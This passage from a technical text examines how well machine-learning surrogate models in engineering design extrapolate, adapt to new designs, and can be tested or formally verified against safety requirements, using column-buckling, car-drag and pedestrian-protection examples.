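Step 2 is cautious, since about 40% of the training cars would fail it. It accepted the people carrier and the sedan, and separate CFD runs confirmed both predictions to within 1.1%. The policy sent the SUV to the solver, and CFD gave a drag reduction of 4.4% instead of the surrogate's predicted 7.0%. After local retraining and a second search, the CFD-confirmed reduction was 8.0%. These results are encouraging, but three designs are too few to estimate how often the policy would accept a bad one.

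### Adding local data and retraining

Engineers can run new simulations beyond the old data, so that the model interpolates for nearby designs instead of extrapolating. Suppose the column team runs a buckling analysis at λ = 150 and gets 88 MPa. A straight line from there to the edge of the old data, 199 MPa at λ = 80, stays within 4 MPa of the true curve between the two points. More columns with λ below 80 would not have helped. Similarly, in the hardest tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025), more training data or training time had little effect or made predictions worse.

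Fan and colleagues also tested their system on a new sedan with different proportions. Before any search, the system compares a new car's h with those of the training cars using three measures: the distance to the nearest car, the average distance to the nearest five, and the similarity in direction. A car fails a distance measure if the distance is above a threshold, and the similarity measure if the similarity is below a threshold. A car that fails at least two of the three counts as OOD. The new sedan failed all three. The team then simulated 150 variants of it, added a new expert, and tuned the surrogate on 120 of the variants together with the old data. They used 15 of the remaining variants for validation and 15 for the final test.

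| On 15 variants of the new sedan | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| R² | −18.42 | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute error in drag coefficient | 0.0406 | 0.0057 |
| Average percentage error | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Cars with an error above 1% | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs of cars in the right order | 60% | 92% |

R² compares the surrogate's squared errors with the spread of the true values:

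R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true drag coefficient of car i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average true value. A perfect surrogate scores 1, predicting the average for every car scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. A score of −18.42 means that the squared errors add up to 19.42 times the sum of the squared deviations of the true values from ȳ, so the root-mean-square error is √19.42 ≈ 4.4 times the standard deviation of the true values.

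A surrogate can have a very negative R² and still have learned something useful. Suppose three cars have drag coefficients of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.29, and the surrogate overestimates each by 0.04. It ranks the cars perfectly, but its squared errors add up to 0.0048, while the squared deviations from the mean drag add up to only 0.0002, so R² = 1 − 24 = −23. Variants of one car have similar drag, so a constant error can lower R² dramatically. The average percentage error is easier to interpret.

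The figures in the table are also hard to reconcile. The two R² values imply that the root-mean-square error fell by a factor of 20, while the mean absolute error fell by a factor of 7. Both can be true only if one of the 15 predictions was off by more than 0.3 before adaptation, which exceeds the original sedan's drag coefficient of 0.27. Such a large error seems unlikely for small variants of one car, so Fan and colleagues may not have calculated all the figures in the same way. The percentage errors and the rankings still suggest a large improvement.

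The test included only 15 cars, so the 67% share with an error above 1% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 40 to 85%. All 15 are variants of the sedan that supplied the new training data, so the test measures accuracy within that family rather than on another unfamiliar car. The best design found in a search with the adapted surrogate had a predicted drag coefficient of 0.260. CFD gave 0.254, which is 7.4% below the original.

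The adaptation needed a third as many simulations as the original dataset. Fan and colleagues compare the adapted surrogate only with the unadapted one, so the new expert's contribution is unknown. A new network trained on the same 120 cars might have done as well. In the earlier tests of fine-tuned car surrogates, pretraining made no difference once a team had 150 new simulations.

For relation shift, the team must also decide what to do with the old outputs. Suppose 450 old simulations give a shape a drag coefficient of 0.30 and 50 runs of a new solver give the same shape 0.27. A surrogate that minimises squared error on all 500 predicts the average, 0.297, which is still close to the old value. The team can drop the old outputs, give them less weight, or add an input that identifies the solver.

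### Adapting without new outputs

Describing a new design is usually easy, while simulating it is expensive. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses the descriptions alone. The team has solved designs from the old range, called the source, and only the inputs of designs from the new range, called the target. One part of the surrogate, φ, turns the inputs into an internal representation, and another part makes the prediction from it. Training minimises

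prediction error on the source + c · (difference between φ(source) and φ(target))

The second term makes the two groups of designs look alike to the predicting part. Some methods compare the covariances of the two groups. Others train a classifier to tell the groups apart and adjust φ until the classifier no longer can. The constant c sets the strength of the adaptation.

No term in this formula measures the prediction error on the target designs. For example, φ could give a column with λ = 150 the same representation as one with λ = 60. The two groups would then match and the source error could be zero, but the surrogate would predict 222 MPa for the λ = 150 column, which fails at 88 MPa.

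*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on four manufacturing and design problems. It split each dataset along its most influential parameter, trained on one side and tested on the other, for a total of 1,508 training runs. The table gives the network with the lowest overall target error on each task at medium difficulty. The last column is the error in a quantity engineers use, measured along one line through the part.

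| Task | Source error after adaptation | Target error, before → after | Engineering quantity on the target, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.020 | 0.261 → 0.199 | Plastic strain: 0.117 → 0.101 |
| Sheet-metal forming | 0.053 | 0.072 → 0.055 | Stress: 0.032 → 0.132 |
| Electric motor | 0.044 | 0.057 → 0.043 | Stress: 0.044 → 0.040 |
| Heat sink | 0.315 | 0.490 → 0.365 | Temperature: 0.023 → 0.030 |

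The overall target error fell by about a quarter on every task. But in sheet-metal forming the stress error quadrupled, and it also rose for the two other networks tested on that task. A team that checked only the overall error would not have noticed that its stress predictions had become much worse. In hot rolling, the target error after adaptation was still ten times the source error.

The source error also fell, by 17 to 26%, so much of the gain may come from better training in general rather than from correcting the shift. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because they show the best combination of adaptation method and selection rule for each network. Choosing it requires the target outputs, which a team in this position would not have. No method was best on every task. Setinek and colleagues select settings such as c by weighting the source errors towards designs that resemble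 the target. This assumes that the relation between input and output has not changed, so the approach cannot correct relation shift.

Test-time adaptation adjusts an already trained surrogate when new designs arrive, which suits a team that no longer has the original dataset. *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues, 2026) introduces SATTS, a method that keeps only eight solved training designs, chosen so that the surrogate's internal representations of them differ as widely as possible. SATTS adjusts the surrogate to bring its representations of the new designs closer to those of the training designs. It also penalises errors on the eight stored designs, so that adaptation does not erase what the surrogate learned, and uses those designs to decide when to stop.

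| Target error on SIMSHIFT | No adaptation | Tent (2021) | SSA (2025) | SATTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.561 | 1.825 | 0.566 | 0.545 |
| Sheet-metal forming | 0.161 | 1.251 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| Electric motor | 0.109 | 1.132 | 0.336 | 0.109 |
| Heat sink | 0.747 | 0.876 | 0.746 | 0.738 |

SATTS reduced the error by 0 to 3% on these tasks. In hot rolling, the error fell by 0.016, less than the standard deviation of 0.019 over 20 runs. The two older methods, designed mainly for images and simpler outputs, often made predictions much worse. Even when Zimmel and colleagues used the true outputs to choose the settings, the error fell by at most 6%. SATTS took less than twice the computing time of SSA.

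SATTS was also applied to models that generate beams and heat-conducting structures. The largest average improvement, 7% in thermal performance, was again much smaller than the variation between runs. These averages leave out designs that failed structurally, so they cannot show whether adaptation made failures more or less common. SATTS also assumes that the relation between input and output does not change.

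### Training for extrapolation

A team normally chooses a surrogate's settings by validating it on a random part of the data, which favors settings that interpolate accurately. For example, two Gaussian processes with different length scales might predict equally well between the training columns but differ widely beyond the last one, and random validation would give no reason to prefer either.

In *Beyond Limits*, Garcia and Naets (2025) propose "leaving the boundary out", which means training candidate models on the interior of the data, validating them on the edge, and keeping the settings that work best there. For the columns, this could mean training on λ from 30 to 70 and validating on 20 to 30 and 70 to 80. Across four applications in mechanical, process and materials engineering, the method consistently gave better extrapolation than an ordinary split, but somewhat worse interpolation.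 It usually selected simpler models. It also narrowed the gap between models that rely on nearby samples and models that fit a trend, which are in principle better suited to extrapolation.

The method needs no new simulations, but the edge can contain most of the data. With 16 variables, as for the DrivAerML cars, the thin outer layer of the design space contains about four fifths of evenly spread designs, so withholding all of it would leave few for training. Edge designs used to select a model also can't give an unbiased estimate of its error. Villumsen et al. (2026), who model industrial batch processes, avoid this bias by withholding whole batches for the final test and choosing model settings with the rest.

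Validation on the edge of the data also can't reveal a new regime. The column team would probably select the quadratic, which is exact up to λ = 126 and wrong beyond it. If engineers know how the true curve behaves further out, they can choose a model that behaves the same way. *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate* (Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues, 2025) found that networks did not learn from the data that a process levels off. The network that extrapolated best had a built-in maximum output, so it had to level off. A built-in maximum helps only when the real process also levels off, and the data may not show at what level.

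### Why a safety factor is not enough

A safety factor can absorb an error of known size. If a surrogate never overestimates strength by more than 10%, dividing its predictions by 1.1 makes them safe. Outside the data, the required factor depends on how far the design is from the data and on what happens there. For the tree in the column example, it grows like this:

| λ | Tree's prediction | True failure stress | Prediction divided by truth |
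|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 199 MPa | 199 MPa | 1.0 |
| 100 | 199 MPa | 171 MPa | 1.2 |
| 120 | 199 MPa | 136 MPa | 1.5 |
| 150 | 199 MPa | 88 MPa | 2.3 |
| 200 | 199 MPa | 49 MPa | 4.0 |

If an engineer applies a safety factor of 1.5 to the tree's prediction, the allowable service stress is 199 / 1.5 = 133 MPa. At λ = 120, the real safety factor is only 136 / 133 = 1.02. The surrogate's error has used up almost all of the margin meant for overloads, weak steel and poor workmanship. At λ = 150, the column would buckle at two thirds of its service load.

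Raising the factor to 2.3 would protect the column at λ = 150 but not the one at λ = 200. Using 2.3 for every design would also make familiar ones needlessly heavy. A tension member, for example, would have 2.3 times as much steel as its strength requires. A team that has measured the error outside the data, as Jeong and colleagues did for pressure drop, can set a larger margin there, but only for designs like those it has simulated. For the column, the team must already know the true failure stress to calculate the factor of 2.3, so it would no longer need the tree's prediction.

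## What can testing against a safety requirement show?

To choose a safety factor, a team needs to know how often its surrogate predicts that an unsafe design is safe. The team can measure this by running the solver on new designs and counting the unsafe ones that the surrogate accepts. The count puts an upper bound on the rate of unsafe acceptances only for designs like those tested.

### Turning a requirement into a test

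"The failure stress must be at least 210 MPa" is a requirement on a column. To test a surrogate against it, the team has to add several details:

| What the team must state | Example for the column surrogate |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Failure stress |
| Direction of error | Only overestimates count |
| Margin | Accept a column only if its prediction is at least 215 MPa |
| Inputs | λ spread evenly from 20 to 80 |
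| Probability | At most 1 column in 1,000 is an unsafe acceptance, with 95% confidence |

The surrogate fails on any column for which it predicts at least 215 MPa and the solver gives less than 210 MPa.

R² and mean absolute error don't show the direction of an error, the margin to a limit or the probability of exceeding it. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model—Orchestrated Workflow* (Ito, Katagiri and colleagues, 2026) reports both R² and prediction intervals for a surrogate model at the carmaker Honda, and comparing the two shows how little R² reveals about whether a design meets a limit. The surrogate predicts 13 measures of leg injury when a car's front hits a pedestrian, such as bending moments in the shin. A design is acceptable if all 13 stay below their thresholds. On held-out simulations, the average R² was 0.87.

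For one of the shin moments, R² was 0.81 and the 95% interval was ±45.5 Nm. If the errors are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 23 Nm. An R² of 0.81 means that this is √0.19 ≈ 0.44 times the standard deviation of the true values, which is therefore about 53 Nm. If the team had sampled designs whose true values were spread twice as widely, the same 23 Nm error would have given an R² of 0.95, but predictions near the threshold would have been no more reliable.

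Ito and colleagues then searched 500 candidate designs and found 35 whose predictions met all 13 thresholds. The search used the predictions without their intervals, so it would accept a design predicted to be 1 Nm below a threshold. They state that selected designs still need a high-fidelity simulation, but they report no such simulations for the 35.

Under a stricter rule, the team would accept a design only if the upper end of every interval is below its threshold. To keep the chance of exceeding any of the 13 upper ends below 5%, the team could allow a 0.38% chance (5% / 13) for each. Split conformal prediction would then need at least 259 calibration designs to give finite upper ends.

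Varshney (2016) argued in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that minimising average error is not always enough for safety. He defined safety in terms of risk, uncertainty from missing knowledge, and the harm that unwanted outcomes cause.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the surrogate makes an unsafe acceptance with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

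(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, traces to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A single failure raises the limit by more than half:

| Independent tests | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
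|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If each test were a 2.9-hour simulation, like those of Yeh's power module, running them one after another would take about a year.

The upper limit is higher than the most likely rate, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such cautious limits in later calculations can backfire. Suppose an old surrogate has a known unsafe rate of 2%, and a new one has passed 100 tests without a failure. The new one's upper limit is 3%, so a team that compares this limit with the old rate would keep the old surrogate. But if every rate was equally plausible before the tests, the new one's expected rate is 1/102, or about 1%.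 Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information about the rate instead. For a surrogate, that could include the record of earlier surrogates used on similar designs.

The upper limit also depends on which designs the team counts. In 3,000 tests with λ spread evenly from 20 to 80, only about 450 columns have a λ above 71 and are too weak for the 210 MPa requirement. The others meet it, so the surrogate can't be unsafe in accepting them. If the tests find no unsafe acceptances, the upper limit on their rate is 3/3,000 = 0.1% for all columns but 3/450 = 0.7% for the weak ones. Optimised designs tend to lie at the boundary between adequate and weak columns, so the team should also concentrate its test designs there.

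If the requirement is 105 MPa, every column with λ from 20 to 80 is strong enough. The surrogate would pass every test in that range, however inaccurate it was, because the range contains no weak columns for it to accept. The ReLU network in the column example would pass all 3,000 tests and then wrongly accept the column at λ = 150.

The zero-failure bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests. If a share ε of the designs in later use comes from elsewhere, and nothing is known about the surrogate's errors there, the overall limit becomes

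unsafe rate ≤ (1 − ε) · 3/n + ε

If 3,000 tests produce no failures and 1% of designs fall outside the tested distribution, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 1.1%. Another 3,000 tests without failures on designs from the same distribution would lower it only to 1.05%.

### From a system's safety target to a model's error rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a model's permitted error rate from a safety target for the whole system. His example is an aircraft braking system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in camera images. The derivation has four steps:

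1. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
2. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
3. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the system's failure rate. It reaches 2 in 10,000 when the network misses 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a failure rate of about 0.5 in 10,000.
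4. Measuring the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, takes 26,393 independent images. This figure comes from a general inequality that Pai describes as pessimistic.

Successive images of one sign look alike, so the misses are not independent. Pai acknowledges this, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement as long as the team verifies the system on realistic, correlated images. But the 10% figure relies on that assumption. A network that misses all 12 images of one in every ten signs and no images of the rest also has a 10% miss rate, yet the system would fail 500 times as often as the target allows. Testing whole approaches to a sign would reveal this problem, but by the rule of three, showing that the system meets the target would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

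A design team could make a similar calculation. Suppose it tolerates one unsafe design in 10,000, and a solver check catches 99% of the unsafe designs that the surrogate accepts. Then up to 1 in 100 of the designs the surrogate accepts can be unsafe, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 300 clean tests instead of 30,000. This calculation also assumes that the surrogate and the solver share few errors. If both leave out buckling, the solver check catches none of the columns that would buckle.

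### Concentrating tests near the limit

Random tests spend most solver runs on designs that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often a given design will fail as its loads and materials vary, have a way to use fewer runs. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, describe the approach in terms of a function g that is zero or negative when the design fails, such as strength minus load. An earlier method by Li and Xiu, on which they build, works like this:

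1. Fit a surrogate to g.
2. Draw many combinations of loads and material properties from their known distributions.
3. Where the surrogate predicts a value of g further than η from zero, accept its verdict.
4. In the "buffer zone" where the prediction is within η of zero, run the solver.
5. Count the share of combinations that fail.

Gaymann and colleagues replace most of the solver runs in step 4 with small local surrogates, which they fit to a few well-chosen runs inside the buffer zone.

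Both methods depend on the first surrogate being right outside the buffer zone. In the column example, suppose the requirement is 150 MPa and η is 10 MPa. The tree predicts 199 MPa at λ = 150, which is 49 MPa above the requirement, so the earlier method would count the column as safe without running the solver. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) argues that a reliability calculation must include the surrogate's prediction error. That error is hard to estimate outside the training data, as the tests of prediction intervals showed.

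### What testing catches

Testing finds systematic bias quickly. Suppose a surrogate overestimates strength by 5 MPa on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 MPa. After 25 solver runs, the average error has a standard error of 5/√25 = 1 MPa, so the bias is obvious.

Testing also finds regions where the surrogate is unreliable, if the tests include designs from them. If such a region makes up 1% of the test distribution, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one design from it. The team must then look at individual errors, because a few bad predictions among 300 hardly change the average.

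Coding errors usually affect many designs, so even a few tests can expose them. In one such error, the battery surrogate received cooling channels without their inlets and outlets. But the test has to start with a new geometry file and go through the same software as a real design, because data already in the surrogate's input format would bypass the faulty conversion.

### What testing misses

Random tests rarely include unusual combinations of conditions. If a failure requires a high load, a thin wall and a hot day, and each occurs independently in 5% of cases, all three occur together in 0.0125% of cases. A test set of 3,000 cases would have a 31% chance of including at least one with all three. For a regime outside the sampling range, such as elastic buckling in the column example, the chance is zero.

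Testing also can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the outputs. All 13 of Ito and colleagues' measures concern the leg, so a bumper and bonnet could satisfy every one and still be more dangerous to a pedestrian's head.

Reusing a test set makes the results too optimistic. A surrogate with a true unsafe rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If a team tries 20 such surrogates, and they fail on different designs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team would then report a 95% upper limit of 1% on the unsafe rate of the surrogate that passed. Ito and colleagues used validation data to choose among 14 types of model for each injury measure, and reported accuracy on test data. This avoids the problem if the two sets are separate.

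Retraining the surrogate on the cases it failed and repeating the same test has a similar effect, because those cases are now in its training data. The team can avoid this by reserving a final test set and using it only once. Even that set doesn't represent the designs a search selects, because the search favors designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates (the optimizer's curse).

Finally, a surrogate reproduces its solver's errors. If the solver also provides the test answers, the surrogate scores well by repeating those errors, and more solver runs won't expose them.

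### Validating the surrogate, the solver and the design

Validation means checking that something is right for its purpose in the real world. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of the field, applies the term to surrogates and simulators alike. In engineering design, there are three things to validate:

| What the team validates | Comparison | What it can find | What it leaves open |
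|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Solver runs on new designs | Bias and weak regions within the sampled range | Solver errors, unsampled designs |
| Solver | Physical experiments | Missing physics, a poor mesh, wrong material data | Conditions unlike the experiments |
| Final design | Solver runs and physical tests of that design | Surrogate errors in the cases run | Cases not run, variation between copies, good designs rejected earlier |

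A small surrogate error can add to a larger solver error. Suppose the surrogate underestimates the solver's stress by 2%, and the solver underestimates the true stress by 10%. If the surrogate predicts a stress of 180 MPa, the true stress is 180 / (0.98 × 0.90) = 204 MPa, which exceeds a limit of 200 MPa. Testing the surrogate against the solver would show only the 2% error.

Ito and colleagues deliberately widened this gap by replacing the front of the car with springs and masses in their simulations, which reduced the problem to ten variables. They used a detailed model of the test leg, and they consider this setup adequate for comparing early styling ideas. Even a surrogate that reproduced all 1,800 simulations perfectly would leave out how the actual bumper structure deforms.

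Running the solver on the chosen design catches most of what a test of the surrogate misses. The team doesn't have to assume that the design resembles those in any test set. One buckling analysis is enough to reject the column at λ = 150, wherever the training data ended. Running the solver also removes the optimism introduced by searching the surrogate, because the search did not select the design for the solver's errors. Some optimism returns if the team runs the solver on many finalists and keeps the best, which favours designs whose performance the solver overestimates.

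The solver check covers only the load cases and physics that the team simulates. A bracket may pass under its main static load and still crack from vibration, which needs a separate analysis.

A physical test includes physics that nobody modelled, but it usually covers very few copies of the design. By the zero-failure formula, one surviving prototype gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate, and ten surviving prototypes give 26%. Measuring the margin is much more informative than recording a pass. If a prototype holds 1.5 times the service load, another copy would have to be a third weaker to fail in service. That is very unlikely if strength varies by only a few percent between copies, but the team has to know the size of that variation from other tests.

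A surrogate makes a conservative error when it rejects a good design. Checking the final design never reveals these errors, because no one simulates the rejects. Ito and colleagues' search rejected 465 of its 500 candidates. If a team ran the solver on 30 of these rejects chosen at random and found them all unacceptable, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the rejects were acceptable.

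### Collecting data by scenario

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines how to fit learned components into established safety engineering. It defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe if its risk is below a level society tolerates. Training a component to minimise average error can make it more accurate in common situations but less accurate in rare ones, even if the rare ones are the most dangerous.

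The National Academies committee describes "scenario-driven development" as a promising alternative. Engineers divide the intended conditions of use into a catalogue of scenarios, then specify how much training data each scenario needs and how that data should vary. They set lower limits on the error rate for scenarios where mistakes would do more harm. A separate team writes its own data requirements, collects its own test data and measures the error in each scenario.

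For a bracket, the scenarios could be combinations of load case and geometry type. Suppose 3,000 clean tests include only 10 simulated crashes. The upper limit on the unsafe rate is then 0.1% overall but 26% for crashes. Dividing the same 3,000 tests equally among ten scenarios would give a limit of about 1% in each.

Adding rare cases deliberately creates a statistical problem. As *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) points out, it conflicts with the usual assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. The failure rate in the tests also no longer equals the rate in use. The computer scientist Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, proposes correcting the failure rate with weights:

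estimated failure rate = (1/n) · sum of P(s)/Q(s) over the failures

Here P(s) is the probability of situation s in normal use and Q(s) is its probability in the tests. If crashes make up 1% of use but 50% of the tests, each failure in a crash situation has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Ten such failures in 1,000 tests then give an estimated failure rate of 10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.02%. In a runway-detection example that Dietterich cites, 57% of deliberately chosen samples were failures, compared with 0.6% of random ones. Weighting the chosen samples gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58%.

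Dietterich also proposes a check on how a model behaves between neighbouring training points x₁ and x₂. The check finds the largest value of

|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|

for α between 0 and 1. This is the greatest distance between the model's curve and a straight line joining its predictions at the two points. If it is large, the team simulates a new case there, retrains the model and repeats the check.

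The check can catch an unwanted spike between two training designs. But it only compares the model with a straight line, so a network that draws a straight line across the gap between joists and girders passes perfectly, however beams in the gap actually behave. A correct curve can also look suspicious if the data are sparse. Johnson's formula, for example, departs from the straight line by 7 MPa between λ = 20 and 80. The check doesn't apply to the column at λ = 150, because there is no second neighbour beyond the last training point. Dietterich presents the check as a thesis proposal and notes that existing methods for computing it may not scale to large networks. He also stresses that no single validation method is enough to ensure safety.

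These ideas come mainly from systems that operate in the world. The National Academies committee names two key functions of machine learning in safety-critical systems, perception and planning-and-control, and a design surrogate performs neither. The scenario catalogue still applies well to design, because engineers already list load cases and failure modes. The committee's conclusion that general performance metrics are not usually sufficient for evaluating safety also applies. Collecting data for a chosen scenario may even be easier in design, since engineers can use a solver to simulate a crash whenever they need to.

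The committee also warns that engineers can't check before deployment whether their examples of unfamiliar inputs represent those the system will receive. A design team is better placed than the developers of a self-driving car, because it can spend a week simulating an unfamiliar bracket before anyone builds it, while the car has to respond to an unfamiliar object within seconds.

Estimating a failure rate for the surrogate itself is harder, because Dietterich's weights require P(s), the probability of each case in use. The team can't specify P(s) in advance for the designs a search will propose, because of feedback covariate shift. But it can often get P(s) for the loads on one chosen design from weather records or measured traffic, and the weighted estimate then applies to that design.

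The committee's concern about unknown hazards is especially relevant to design. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), Dietterich argues that optimising for cost or weight produces designs near the limit of feasibility. Such designs withstand the hazards that engineers considered but are vulnerable to others. For example, a bracket thinned to its static stress limit may lack the material that would have protected it from vibrations that the engineers did not simulate.

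## What can mathematical proof guarantee about a learned model?

After 3,000 clean tests, a surrogate may still fail on one design in a thousand, and a search may find that design. Neural-network verification replaces the sample of test inputs with a proof about all inputs in a bounded set X. The team states a property of the output, such as "the predicted stress stays below 200 MPa", and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

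for every x in X, the property holds for f̂(x)

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in X that violates the property. Showing that none exists proves the property. X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier calculates limits on the output instead of trying each input.

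### Bounding a network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network predicts the stress in a bracket from x, the sideways offset of its load, which lies between −1 and 1 mm:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x)

stress = 150 + 30h₁ + 30h₂ MPa

At least one of the two neurons is always zero, so the predicted stress really runs from 150 to 180 MPa. The simplest verification method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight by the upper end. For the upper bound, it swaps the ends. Here that gives:

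1. The input to h₁ is x, which runs from −1 to 1. The input to h₂ is −x, which also runs from −1 to 1.
2. ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 1.
3. The stress therefore lies between 150 and 150 + 30 + 30 = 210 MPa.

This bound is sound, because the network never predicts more than 210 MPa, but it is 30 MPa above the network's true maximum. With a limit of 200 MPa, the method would fail to prove that the predictions stay within the limit, even though they do. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, although both depend on the same x. The network would need x = 1 and x = −1 at once to reach 210 MPa.

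Better methods keep track of x. If the input z of a ReLU runs from a negative value l to a positive value u, a straight line bounds it from above:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these inequalities, x cancels and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which gives an exact upper bound of 180 MPa on the stress.

Even these bounds can be too loose in larger networks, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes, so verifiers combine them with branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. Splitting the bracket's range at x = 0 leaves only one active neuron in each half, and plain interval arithmetic then gives 180 MPa for both. With enough time, splitting settles every such question for a ReLU network. But each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-complete,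 so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Bounds also become looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced line bounds with intervals in parts of some digit-recognition networks. The output bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and up to about 790 in a six-layer network.

### What a bound on the output leaves out

These proofs cover only the network's behavior, not the real bracket's. In the column example, the ReLU network's prediction falls in a straight line from 199 MPa at λ = 80 to 111 MPa at λ = 150. A verifier could quickly prove that the prediction stays between those values and never rises as slenderness increases. Both statements are true, but the column at λ = 150 fails at 88 MPa, well below the predicted 111 MPa.

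Proofs of this kind are more useful when engineers know a condition that every correct answer must satisfy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two such cases from industry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that predict the remaining life of mechanical parts from sensor readings, and verifiers have to check, for example, that the prediction moves in the right direction when readings change. Other networks predict settings for running an electricity grid. The verifier checks whether these settings satisfy the power-balance equations within a tolerance for every load close to a known one, so a proof limits how far the predictions for those loads can depart from this physics.

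A stress surrogate usually has no such equation to check against. The team knows the true stress only where it has run the solver, and the true stress could spike between two runs. Proving anything about the true stress there requires an assumption about how it behaves between runs.

### Overestimation with a guarantee

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, assume that the true function is monotonic: it never decreases when any input increases. They want a surrogate that never underestimates a quantity such as braking distance, where an underestimate could be deadly. The method has five steps:

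1. Cover the whole input domain with boxes.
2. Calculate the true value at the upper corner of each box, where every input is at its highest.
3. Require the network to return at least that value at the box's lower corner.
4. Train a network whose weights are never negative and whose activations never decrease, so that its output can't fall when an input rises. Penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.
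5. Check the requirement at every lower corner. If the network misses any, enlarge it and train again.

For any input x in a box, it follows that

f̂(x) ≥ f̂(lower corner) ≥ f(upper corner) ≥ f(x)

The first inequality holds because of how the network is built, the second because of the check in step 5, and the third because the true function is monotonic.

This guarantee makes the network less accurate. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs v²/10 metres to stop. If one box runs from 20 to 30 m/s, the network must return at least 90 m at 20 m/s, where the true distance is 40 m. With boxes 1 m/s wide, that minimum falls to 44.1 m. Gauffriau and colleagues save effort by splitting boxes only where the function changes a lot.

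They tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs, using 150,000 solved cases on a grid:

| Network | Root-mean-square error | Test cases not underestimated | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65% | no |
| Trained on true values plus 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Overestimating network | 309.3 | 100% | yes |

The guarantee increased the typical error almost a hundredfold. Gauffriau and colleagues consider this acceptable for their application, in which the aircraft takes a certain action less often. They give no units or output range, so the loss of accuracy is hard to judge for other uses. Most of this loss comes from the boxes, because the values required at their lower corners were on average 263 above the true ones. An even grid of 150,000 points in six dimensions has only about seven values per variable, and halving the width of every box would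 take 64 times as many points.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption, but it can hold even where the physics changes. A column's failure stress never rises with λ, whether the column yields or buckles. For strength, the team needs a guaranteed underestimate, which the same method provides with the corners swapped. If the team has one result at λ = 150, it knows that every column with λ between 80 and 150 withstands at least 88 MPa, even if it doesn't know about elastic buckling. Without that result, it knows only that the column at λ = 150 is no stronger than 199 MPa, which is an upper bound when it needs a lower one. The assumption fails for a wing because lift rises up to stall and then falls. If the peak lies inside a box, the value at the upper corner can be below it, and the surrogate could underestimate the load on the wing.

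### Collision-avoidance tables

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-studied case because its reference function is completely known. ACAS X systems advise pilots to climb, descend or turn when another aircraft comes too close. They look up a score for each possible piece of advice in a table covering every combination of positions and speeds on a grid. The table is too large for the memory of certified aircraft computers, so researchers compress it into neural networks.

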